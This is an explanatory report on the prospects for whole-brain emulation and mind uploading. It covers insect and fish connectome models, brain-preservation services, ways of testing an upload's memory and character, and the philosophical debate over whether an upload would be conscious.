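The fruit fly's nervous system is the best mapped of any animal with complex behaviour. The FlyWire consortium published a map of a female's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map took about 33 person-years. In June 2026, researchers led by groups at Harvard and Princeton published a map of one female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with around 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

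There is no matching record of the fly's brain activity. Air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and blur the view. In 2025 one group surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times per second, but the depth resolution was about 10 micrometres, too coarse to distinguish individual neurons, which are typically 2 to 6 micrometres across.

Philip Shiu and colleagues in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley therefore tried to get as far as possible from the wiring alone. Their 2024 model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and gives each connection the weight

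w_ij = W · σ_j · n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and σ_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The synapse counts come from the map. The signs come from another program, which guesses each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. W is a single number for the entire brain, and the only one that the modellers fitted. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second would drive motor neuron MN9, which helps extend the fly's mouthpart, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

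Every neuron in the model has the same threshold, time constant and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, counts this simplicity as a strength because it makes the model transparent enough to refute. The modellers could activate virtual taste neurons, list the cells that fired on the way to the motor neuron MN9, and then switch on those cells with light in living flies to see whether the mouthpart came out. They also silenced neurons and compared the model with calcium recordings. Of 164 predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, about 149 (91%) were correct.

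That is an impressive score for a model with one fitted number. It suggests that in some circuits, which neurons connect to which matters more than the details of each cell. But biologists already understood the feeding and grooming circuits well, and W was fitted to one of them. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal, and never learns. Shiu is a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so its favourable summary of the model isn't independent.

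A better model requires measurements of how strongly neurons affect each other in a living fly. The brain has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them, roughly two million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues proposed measuring just those. This works only if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi's results show that this assumption often fails in worms, and nobody has checked it across a whole fly brain.

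### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell, and eats. The company then announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a body in a physics simulator. The posts drew millions of views.

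Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more cautious. It calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credits the published connectome and earlier models built on it. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", and asked for a publication containing such evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, conceded in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria.

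The critics are right to object to the word "uploaded". Eon had one fly's wiring, but not its body or measurements of its synapses' strengths, and the simulation had no way to learn. Engineers also built the link between the brain's output and the body's movements, so the video can't show how much of the walking came from the connectome.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper from August 2026, shows why that link matters. Tuthill (2026) and three co-authors attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the wiring had nothing to do with walking. The researchers call their result biologically meaningless. It doesn't prove that Eon's fly works the same way, but it does mean that lifelike movement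 is weak evidence of a faithful brain model. Shuffling the connections to see whether the fly still walks would be a useful check.

Hobbyists soon put the male fly's map to similar use. According to Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, the programmer Alex Wormuth used it to play the video game *Doom* within days of the map's release. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's visual neurons, and software turns the resulting activity into moves and shots. Wormuth also tried to include learning: when the character gets hurt, a pulse to two dopamine neurons changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Leong took the demonstrations as proof of the map's practical value, but Wormuth said in PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* that there was no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer. An earlier version had failed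 its conditioning tests.

### The larval zebrafish

The young zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record almost the entire brain at work at the level of single cells. They can do this with a microscope because the fish is transparent. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish for about two hours. They held its head still but left its tail free, and projected moving patterns, flashes and dots around it. Electrical signals from the tail showed how hard the fish was trying to swim, and the patterns moved in response. Afterwards they imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

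The microscope took one picture of the brain every 0.9 seconds. Neurons can fire dozens of times in that interval, and calcium is only an indirect sign of firing, so the recording shows slow changes in activity rather than individual spikes.

ZAPBench is a forecasting test built on this recording. A model sees either 4 or 256 time steps of activity and has to predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score at h steps ahead is the mean absolute error,

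MAE(h) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

taken over all neurons and all starting points in the test data. One of the nine kinds of visual experience never appears in training, which tests whether a model can handle something new.

Most of the models beat simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron will continue at its recent average. A network that worked on the raw three-dimensional video did best overall, and training it first on two other fish didn't help. Several of the models predicted each neuron from its own past alone. A model can therefore do reasonably well on this benchmark with no information about the brain's wiring, and a low error wouldn't be enough to make it an emulation. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) also predicts the fish's behaviour from its brain activity, using recordings from an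 older dataset, but it still learns from activity rather than from a map of synapses.

Other groups have started with a circuit or a behaviour. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from about 3,000 mapped neurons involved in eye movement. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies across groups of neurons, measured in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues modelled the response that keeps a fish in place when its surroundings seem to drift, using one unit to represent a whole population of neurons. They put the model into a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water by sight.

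The connectome has now appeared, but only as a draft. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, offers researchers the wiring of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish and activity from the same animal. Chen (2026) reports in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* that the team has matched activity to wiring for most of the neurons. The animal appears to be the ZAPBench fish, since the age, team and tasks match. The team expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years in total, and users of the early data may not submit papers on it before December 2027. Harvard has also released Fish1, a separate dataset from a seven-day-old fish with 187,053 cell bodies, some labelled as excitatory or inhibitory.

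If *Fish Fire&Wire* does come from the ZAPBench fish, the recording covers a smaller share of its neurons than researchers first thought. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated 70% to 80%, assuming the brain has about 100,000 neurons. With a total of 140,000, the share would be 51%. The draft also includes sensory and motor structures outside the brain, so the two totals may not cover quite the same cells. Even so, this is the most promising dataset for learning how function follows from structure in a vertebrate, because modellers can now check predictions from the wiring against the same neurons' recorded activity.

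Januszewski and Jain describe a smaller project, led by Columbia University, that studied learning in part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish. The researchers combined a wiring map with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They modelled only one circuit, but this is progress on learning, which is what whole-brain models lack most.

### Mice and humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest dense map of mouse brain, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the cells. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. In other experiments, microscopes have recorded up to a million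 neurons at once in mouse cortex, a little over 1% of the brain's neurons. Modellers have simulated regions such as a 50,000-neuron column of visual cortex, but nobody has a realistic model of the whole mouse brain.

The US National Institutes of Health began BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 to develop the tools for a complete map of the mouse brain. Current projects are aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, which is 2% to 3% of the brain. Also in 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full map could take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in proofreading alone. Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million would be enough. That is about $1.40 per neuron, whereas recent zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 per neuron. To make up this seventyfold difference, Schons is counting on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automatic proofreading, which no one has yet combined at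 the scale of a mouse brain. Mouse neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish.

The best map of a human brain covers a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. By the 2025 report, reviewers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

Attempts to simulate large brains began long before such maps existed. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne. Ten years later it published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a sliver of rat cortex. An algorithm had filled in most of the connections from statistics about the cells. Markram had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within a decade. The European Union's Human Brain Project adopted that goal in 2013, but hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its direction the following year. The project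 shifted towards research tools and databases, and ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

The Fudan University team's 2024 model came closest to the human brain in size, with 86 billion neurons. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. The team also had to cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. If the brain has 170 trillion synapses, as the 2025 report estimates, the shortfall would be closer to threefold.

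The run showed that computers can simulate a network with roughly as many neurons as a human brain. It showed very little about whether anyone can copy a human brain, because its cell-to-cell wiring was guessed from an MRI scan. Shiu's fly model has about 1/700,000 as many neurons, but it is much better evidence for emulation because its wiring was mapped from a real fly brain and experiments could prove its predictions wrong.

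### If nobody can emulate a worm, why expect a human?

Critics of brain emulation often point out that scientists have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans for 40 years and still can't make a computer behave like the worm. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so to these critics, emulating the 86 billion in a human brain looks hopeless.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second as it crawls. Its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. By Schons's account, the best recordings reach about half the neurons in a worm held still and under a third in one that moves freely. A computer from the 1980s could have run the equations for 300 simple neurons, but modellers lack the data to set the parameters.

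The critics' argument is strong, but a wiring diagram probably explains less in a worm than in a fly, because many of the worm's neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and its chemical signals bypass the synapses. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no large organisation is dedicated to emulating the worm. The fly model also weakens the critics' argument, since it produced useful predictions from a then-new map of a brain more than 400 times larger than the worm's.

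Movement can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2023 recordings captured about half the neurons in freely crawling worms, which is more than Schons suggests. Modellers also lack the electrical properties of most of the cells, the strengths of the synapses and the effects of the neuropeptides, many of which researchers can measure in worms that are held still. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to do this systematically by stimulating every neuron and recording the responses. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which would be a lot of work for one laboratory but manageable for a well-funded institute.

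Forty years of work on the worm have shown that a connectome isn't enough for emulation, though not that emulation is impossible. This is a serious problem for uploading, because an upload would depend on reading each neuron's behaviour from preserved tissue. Nobody has yet managed that for all 300 neurons of a worm, where it would be easiest to try and to check.

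## Would a scan capture one person's memories and character?

The first human brain emulation will probably be generic rather than a copy of one person. Schons expects this because modellers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a first human emulation covers only the generic kind.

Pooling data from many people works for features that human brains share. Recordings from a thousand people can show how one type of neuron usually fires, but not what one of those people ate for breakfast on their wedding day. Averaging their memories wouldn't recover any one person's. A generic emulation could still help researchers study mental illness, because it only has to be typical. An emulation of a particular person has to match that person's brain, including the ways in which it is unusual.

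An emulation of one person would probably combine the wiring of that person's own brain with standard behaviour for each cell type, taken from other people's brains. Whether this would capture the person's memories and character depends on where the brain stores them.

### Where are long-term memories stored?

A dead brain still contains its wiring and clues to the strength of each synapse, such as the synapse's size and number of receptors. It also retains molecular details, including the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, chemical tags on DNA and proteins, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. The electrical activity is gone, along with the differences in ion concentration that powered it. An upload can therefore have the original's memories only if those memories can survive the loss of that activity.

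Long-term memories evidently survive when the brain's electrical activity stops. For some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain is electrically silent and stop the circulation for as long as half an hour, and patients routinely recover with their minds intact. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, add evidence from drugs that stop cells making proteins. These drugs disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them during training or shortly afterwards, but have no effect on recall if given six or more days later. By then the memory seems to have become stable.

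Synapses are the leading candidate for where the brain stores memories. *What is memory?* (Poo, 2016) traces the idea to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that memories reside in groups of neurons whose connections strengthen when the cells are active together. In 2012, researchers tagged the hippocampal neurons involved in one of an animal's memories and later made the animal recall it by activating them with light. Researchers have since erased memories, created false ones and linked separate ones. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) concluded that the synaptic theory had a great deal of support but still no conclusive proof.

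Dendritic spines are the tiny bumps on which neurons receive many of their inputs. In mature hippocampal neurons, spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something other than the spine must record where it belongs. That record may well be structural too, perhaps a cluster of proteins, but a scan that captured only visible synapses would miss it. A brain that cooled for hours before fixation might also have fewer spines than it had in life.

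Another puzzle is representational drift, in which the set of neurons that respond to a familiar place or smell can gradually change, although the animal still recognises it. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* contrasts this drift with stable synapses. Drift makes it harder to locate a memory in a scan. It is less of a problem for emulation, because a complete copy would include whichever neurons responded to the place or smell on the day of the scan.

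Work on frozen tissue gives the structural view some further support. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren*, researchers replaced the water in mouse brain tissue with a fluid that turns glassy instead of forming ice. After several days in storage, with all activity halted, the thawed neurons could send and respond to signals again, and tissue from a region important for learning kept some of the processes involved in forming memories. The experiment didn't show that any particular memory had survived.

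### What do neuroscientists and doctors think?

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed two groups by email. They received responses from 33 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory (a response rate of only 12%) and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference (only 7%). Of these, 230 finished the survey. The invitation didn't reveal the specific questions, which reduces the risk that brain preservation enthusiasts were overrepresented.

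Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". But most also thought that extracting a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Only 45.6% agreed that a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, could in principle be read from a static snapshot of the brain, even one that included every biomolecule, while 32.1% disagreed. Many thought that reading the memory would also require recordings of brain activity or information about what the animal had experienced.

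An upload wouldn't need anyone to decode its memories, but it would need far more of the stored information to be intact. The survey asked about both tasks:

| What researchers would have | What they would try to do | Median probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| A successfully preserved brain | Decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| A detailed structural map of one animal's brain, and activity recordings from others of its species | Build an emulation that accurately reproduces that animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
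| A complete structural map and detailed recordings of the same animal's brain cells | Build the same kind of emulation | 62% |

The middle row is closest to the case of a human upload, because nobody can record every cell in a living person's brain. All three questions were about what is possible in theory, and respondents were told to assume that the preservation had worked.

Answers clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the 41% median. The memory specialists had a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 25 specialists finished the survey, too few to rule out a real gap. The researchers have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book on "how and why we should abolish death".

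The same team put a similar question to 334 US physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for verified doctors (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). The survey described an elderly patient with an intact mind who has a cardiac arrest. The patient is preserved within minutes, and scans and biopsies show intact structure down to the synapses, with key biomolecules in place. The physicians estimated the probability that "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality had survived, such that revival might be possible even in the distant future.

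The median answer was 25.5%, and medians by specialty ranged from about 20% to 30%. On a separate question, 27.9% of the physicians found eventual revival plausible and 47.0% found it implausible.

The 25.5% estimate assumes a nearly perfect procedure, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a preservation service will work. It also depends on both whether the information survives and whether anyone could ever use it, so a doctor who was sure of the first and doubtful about the second might still give a low number. Few of these physicians are likely to be experts on how memories are stored. The neuroscientists' answers are better evidence on that point, but they vary widely.

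### The rules for changing

An upload would also need the right update rules. These work on several timescales, and neuroscientists know less about the slower ones.

The fastest changes, when a neuron fires or a busy synapse temporarily strengthens or weakens, take milliseconds to seconds. The Hodgkin–Huxley and Tsodyks–Markram models describe these fairly well.

Over minutes to hours, synapses change more lastingly. In many experiments the direction of the change depends on which neuron fires first. A common textbook rule is:

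Δw = +A · e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B · e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, Δt is the time between the two spikes, A and B set the largest possible changes, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a sending neuron that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one strengthens the synapse by about 0.6%. At 60 milliseconds, the gain is only 0.05%. But measured results vary a lot with the brain region and how experimenters stimulate the cells, and nobody knows how well such rules describe a brain during normal activity.

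Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. This process involves gene activity and protein production, and sleep, stress and hormones all affect it. To work out the rules that govern it, researchers would like to follow the same synapses in an intact brain for weeks and also see their molecules, but destructive scanning can capture a brain only once.

An emulation with frozen synapses would leave out every brain process slower than a few seconds. It might recognise an old friend and answer a question, because those abilities use connections that already exist. It could also hold a thought briefly through ongoing neural activity. A few minutes later it would have no record of the conversation, and its behaviour might already be going wrong, because it would lack the small, constant adjustments that keep a living brain's activity stable.

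Getting a rule wrong could be worse than leaving it out. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants change how people process emotions. Lack of sleep makes it harder to retain what one has learned. Some studies have linked a change of a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to small differences in how people think. By contrast, people can lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery and still think and speak. It seems a brain can tolerate a lot of missing tissue, while a slight chemical change throughout the brain can alter mood, learning and character.

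This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the update rules, because sedatives also change how neurons fire from moment to moment. And most people who take antidepressants remain recognisably themselves. An upload with slightly wrong chemistry might be like the original person permanently on an untested drug.

Errors in learning could also build up. Suppose a faulty rule strengthened certain synapses by an extra 0.1% every waking hour. After 30 days of 16 waking hours each, they would be about 1.6 times their proper strength (1.001⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 1.6). Real brains have mechanisms that pull synapses back into range, but an emulation would have them only if modellers had got those rules right too.

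A laboratory could measure the rules directly by growing human neurons of a known type from stem cells, giving them a chosen pattern of input, and fixing them after a set time to examine their molecules. Each measurement would record how a given type of cell, starting in a given state, responded to a given input. Growing the cells takes one to three months, and materials and microscope time might cost $30 to $100 per measurement. Including equipment, a million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The larger programme would cost more than the microscopes in the cheaper scanning plan, which would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

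Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules neurons follow. Most of this work might be needed only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in these basic rules, and a DNA test could identify many of the genetic differences. But neurons in a dish don't experience sleep, childhood or psychological stress, so rules learned from them might not apply to a brain.

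### Preserving a brain for later

Some people hope to have their brains preserved now and read later, rather than wait for this research. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the best-tested method, technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a toxic fixative, through the blood vessels. As Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* explains, the fixative locks the brain's proteins in place and stops metabolism at once, which also kills the patient by today's standards. They then add antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes glassy, without forming ice crystals that would tear the tissue.

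Researchers at the company 21st Century Medicine published the method in 2015. Their rabbit brain won the Brain Preservation Foundation's Small Mammal Prize, and a pig brain later won the Large Mammal Prize. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows some of the electron microscope images used to evaluate the pig brain. To win the second prize, the team had to preserve the connectome of a whole large brain, but did not have to recover any memories from it.

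The scientist who led that work co-founded Nectome to offer the procedure to people. The company became notorious in 2018, when MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* described a trial on the body of a woman who had been dead for a couple of hours. The MIT Media Lab then ended its contract with the company (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). By then people had put down more than $200,000 in deposits.

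Nectome is selling brain preservation again. In the 2026 post *Less Dead*, its founder writes that the new procedure can preserve every synapse in enough detail that, according to current neuroscience, long-term memories survive. Neuroscientists are less sure, with a median estimate of a 41% chance of recovering even some memories from a brain in ideal condition.

The prize-winning animals were sedated and still breathing when the procedure began. For people, the law requires the team to wait until the heart has stopped, after which the blood vessels soon become hard to flush. Nectome therefore tested a version for use after an assisted death. A reader of *Less Dead* noted that the company's preprint describes five pigs. The first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube, and the next three worked, the last after a 14-minute delay. The reader also complained that the team had examined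 only a few sites in each brain and published no quantitative data. The three successes show that the procedure can work in a large animal, but they are little help in estimating how often it would work in sick, elderly people.

In replies to readers, Nectome's founder said the company had not yet preserved anyone. It operates only in Oregon, where terminally ill visitors can also use the state's assisted-dying law, and it accepts only scheduled deaths because it allows about 12 minutes to begin preservation. The initial price is $250,000, with discounts for paying in advance. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reposted a news report in which Nectome's Borys Wróbel said that clients would donate their bodies to research, and that the company would keep them essentially indefinitely in the hope that someone could one day read the information. Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit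 competitor, lists chemical fixation of the brain for $45,000 in *Services* and sends technicians to clients who die elsewhere in the continental United States.

Most deaths won't allow such speed. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with motor neurone disease who asked a German hospital to preserve her brain. She died at home, and the doctors couldn't remove her brain until 20 hours later. They could still see synapses under the microscope, but the tissue was full of holes. They had told her that reading memories or restoring brain function from an archived brain was speculation about the distant future.

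Good electron microscope images show that people could trace the connections in the places sampled. They don't establish that the rest of the brain is equally well preserved, that a synapse's strength can be worked out from its appearance, or that every important molecule has survived. Glutaraldehyde should hold most proteins in place, but it can also stop antibodies from reaching them, which would make the molecular part of a scan harder.

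People who work in brain preservation generally accept traceable connections between neurons as evidence that memories have survived. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 of them. Seventeen said that finding such connections in enough samples would make them more than 95% confident that most long-term memories and the information critical to identity had survived. Four said that no such indirect measurement could convince them. One respondent wanted experiments showing that mammals' memories survive when their connections do, which seems the right evidence to ask for.

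### How could anyone test an upload?

Such an experiment could start with mice. One team would train each mouse on one of many mazes and preserve its brain. A second team, which didn't know the mazes, would try to work out the route from a scan of each brain. If a maze had ten left-or-right turns, a random guess would get the whole route right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a few successes would be strong evidence.

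With a working emulation, the second team could test the virtual mouse in the maze. Emulations of untrained mice should fail, and those of mice trained on a different maze should take the wrong turns. Researchers could also remove one feature at a time, such as the differences in synaptic strength or in excitability, and see when the memory disappeared. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that this would help show which features store the memory.

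Before being scanned, a person could prepare a harder test by writing questions about private memories that appear in no diary, message or photograph, and sealing the answers. Some questions should be about events that never happened, to check whether the upload invents memories, as the language model in the diary example would be expected to do. A model trained on the person's writings should take the same test as a control. If it did as well as the upload, the test would be too easy.

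Character needs a different comparison, since people don't answer personality questions the same way twice. The person could answer several hundred questions about choices, tastes and moral dilemmas, and repeat them a month later. One possible score is:

fidelity = (upload's agreement − stranger's agreement) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves − stranger's agreement)

If the person repeated 85% of their answers, a similar stranger matched 45%, and the upload matched 75%, the score would be (75 − 45) ÷ (85 − 45) = 0.75. A score near 1 would mean the upload resembled the person about as closely as the person resembled themselves a month later. The score wouldn't show whether the upload was conscious or the same person.

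The update rules would take longest to check. Before the scan, researchers could measure how fast the person learns a list of words or a new piano piece, how much they forget over several weeks, and how their mood recovers after bad news. The upload would then do similar tasks with new material. Destructive scanning rules out a side-by-side comparison, so researchers could not go back and measure anything they had missed. They would also have to allow for ordinary change, perhaps by giving the same tests a year apart to living people of the same age.

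## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Even if an upload passed every test of memory, character and learning, we might still not know whether it has any experiences or, if it does, whether it is the person who was scanned.

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, such as what it is like for a person to taste coffee or have a headache. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) separates consciousness from identity by imagining a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. A conscious upload might likewise be a different person from the original. If the upload were unconscious, the question of identity would hardly matter, because nobody would be there to experience having survived.

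### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A full description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that determine each part's next state from the other parts and outside inputs. A brain and a computer could fit the same description. Biological theorists think consciousness requires living tissue.

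Intuition doesn't settle whether an upload would be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle reproduce the brain's functional organisation, and found it bizarre that a group mind might result. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers replies that 100 billion neurons do produce a mind, even though that seems just as strange.

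Chalmers tries to break this tie with a thought experiment about gradual replacement:

1. Suppose consciousness does require neurons. Then a silicon copy of a patient's brain, with exactly the same functional organisation, would experience nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn the brain into that copy in small steps, replacing each neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The patient would behave normally throughout.
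3. The patient has rich experience at the start and none at the end, so experience must either vanish at one step or fade over many.
4. If it vanished at one step, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it faded, a patient partway through would be conscious but wrong about nearly all of their experience. Chalmers calls this patient Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he actually sees pale pink and feels a mild twinge.
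6. Joe is rational and paying attention. It is very implausible that such a person could be so wrong about his own experience, so experience doesn't fade, and the silicon copy is conscious.

A companion argument is meant to show that the copy would also have the same kind of experiences as the patient. Suppose a red apple looked red to the patient but blue to the silicon copy. Then at some point in the series, replacing at most a tenth of the brain would significantly change how the apple looked. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that part as a backup circuit, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour the patient saw, but the patient would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading experience.

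The switch works much like the button Moravec gave his patient, and Chalmers admits there would be no point in building it. The patient would report no change whatever happened to their experience, because both circuits would produce the same speech. Chalmers offers the thought experiments as reasons to find functionalism plausible, not as proof.

### Could anyone be that wrong about their own experience?

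The philosopher John Searle is the best-known critic of the idea that a program could have a mind, but he doesn't rule out conscious machines. In a passage quoted in *Searle on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he calls it a factual question whether silicon chips, or even beer cans, could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. He denies only that running a program is enough to produce a mind. He argues that a program handles symbols by their form, and a programmer can let them stand for anything, whereas thoughts have a meaning of their own. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library summarise this as syntax without semantics.

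Searle also imagined what gradual replacement of neurons with chips might feel like. Doctors hold up a red object to a patient who is going blind. The patient wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly say that they see a red object. They know what they are experiencing but have lost control of what they say. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons fire exactly as before and Searle would hardly attribute the new thought to the chips. That seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of everything that happens in the brain.

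A doubter's better reply is that Joe is wrong about his own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that the switch would leave the signals reaching the front of the brain unchanged, so introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience. Some blind patients insist that they can see, so large mistakes do happen. Chalmers answers that those patients have impaired reasoning and Joe doesn't. But Joe's chips reproduce whatever his neurons would have made him say, so he would praise the bright red uniforms whether or not his experience had faded. Someone who distrusts the reports of a fully silicon copy therefore has little reason to trust Joe's when his brain is half silicon.

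The argument therefore rests on the claim that any rational being's judgements about its experience match that experience. Chalmers points out that denying this has an odd consequence: if a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, our own experience might be shifting all the time as the molecules in our brains change. It is reasonable to extend the claim to other materials, but we have observed the match only in brains made of neurons.

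### Does the computer's own wiring matter?

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that even a perfect emulation could lack experience. Its supporters start from the features of experience, ask what a physical system must be like to have them, and conclude that consciousness depends on how the system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. They measure this with Φ (phi), which is zero if the whole generates no more information than its parts do separately.

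Two systems can do the same job and have different values of Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that give identical outputs and pass through equivalent internal states, yet differ in causal structure. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a system without feedback loops can in general perform any computation, though perhaps not practically. But *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a network with no feedback has zero Φ, and compares a brain and its digital simulation to two systems that do the same job but differ in Φ.

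The mismatch would be large in an upload. If 44,000 chips ran 86 billion neurons, each chip would handle about two million, using the same circuits for one neuron after another. The synapses would be numbers in memory rather than physical connections. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that, under this theory, the physical connections count and the software running on them does not. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example in which an ordinary computer simulates a small integrated system, but the computer's causal structure is fundamentally different from the system's.

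Supporters of the theory can accept part of Chalmers's story about the surgery. If each chip replaced one neuron and had the same physical connections, the patient might well stay conscious. In their view, consciousness would be lost when engineers moved the computation to an ordinary data centre. The objection therefore applies to conventional hardware, including the AI chips in current cost estimates, but not necessarily to neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are physically arranged like networks of neurons.

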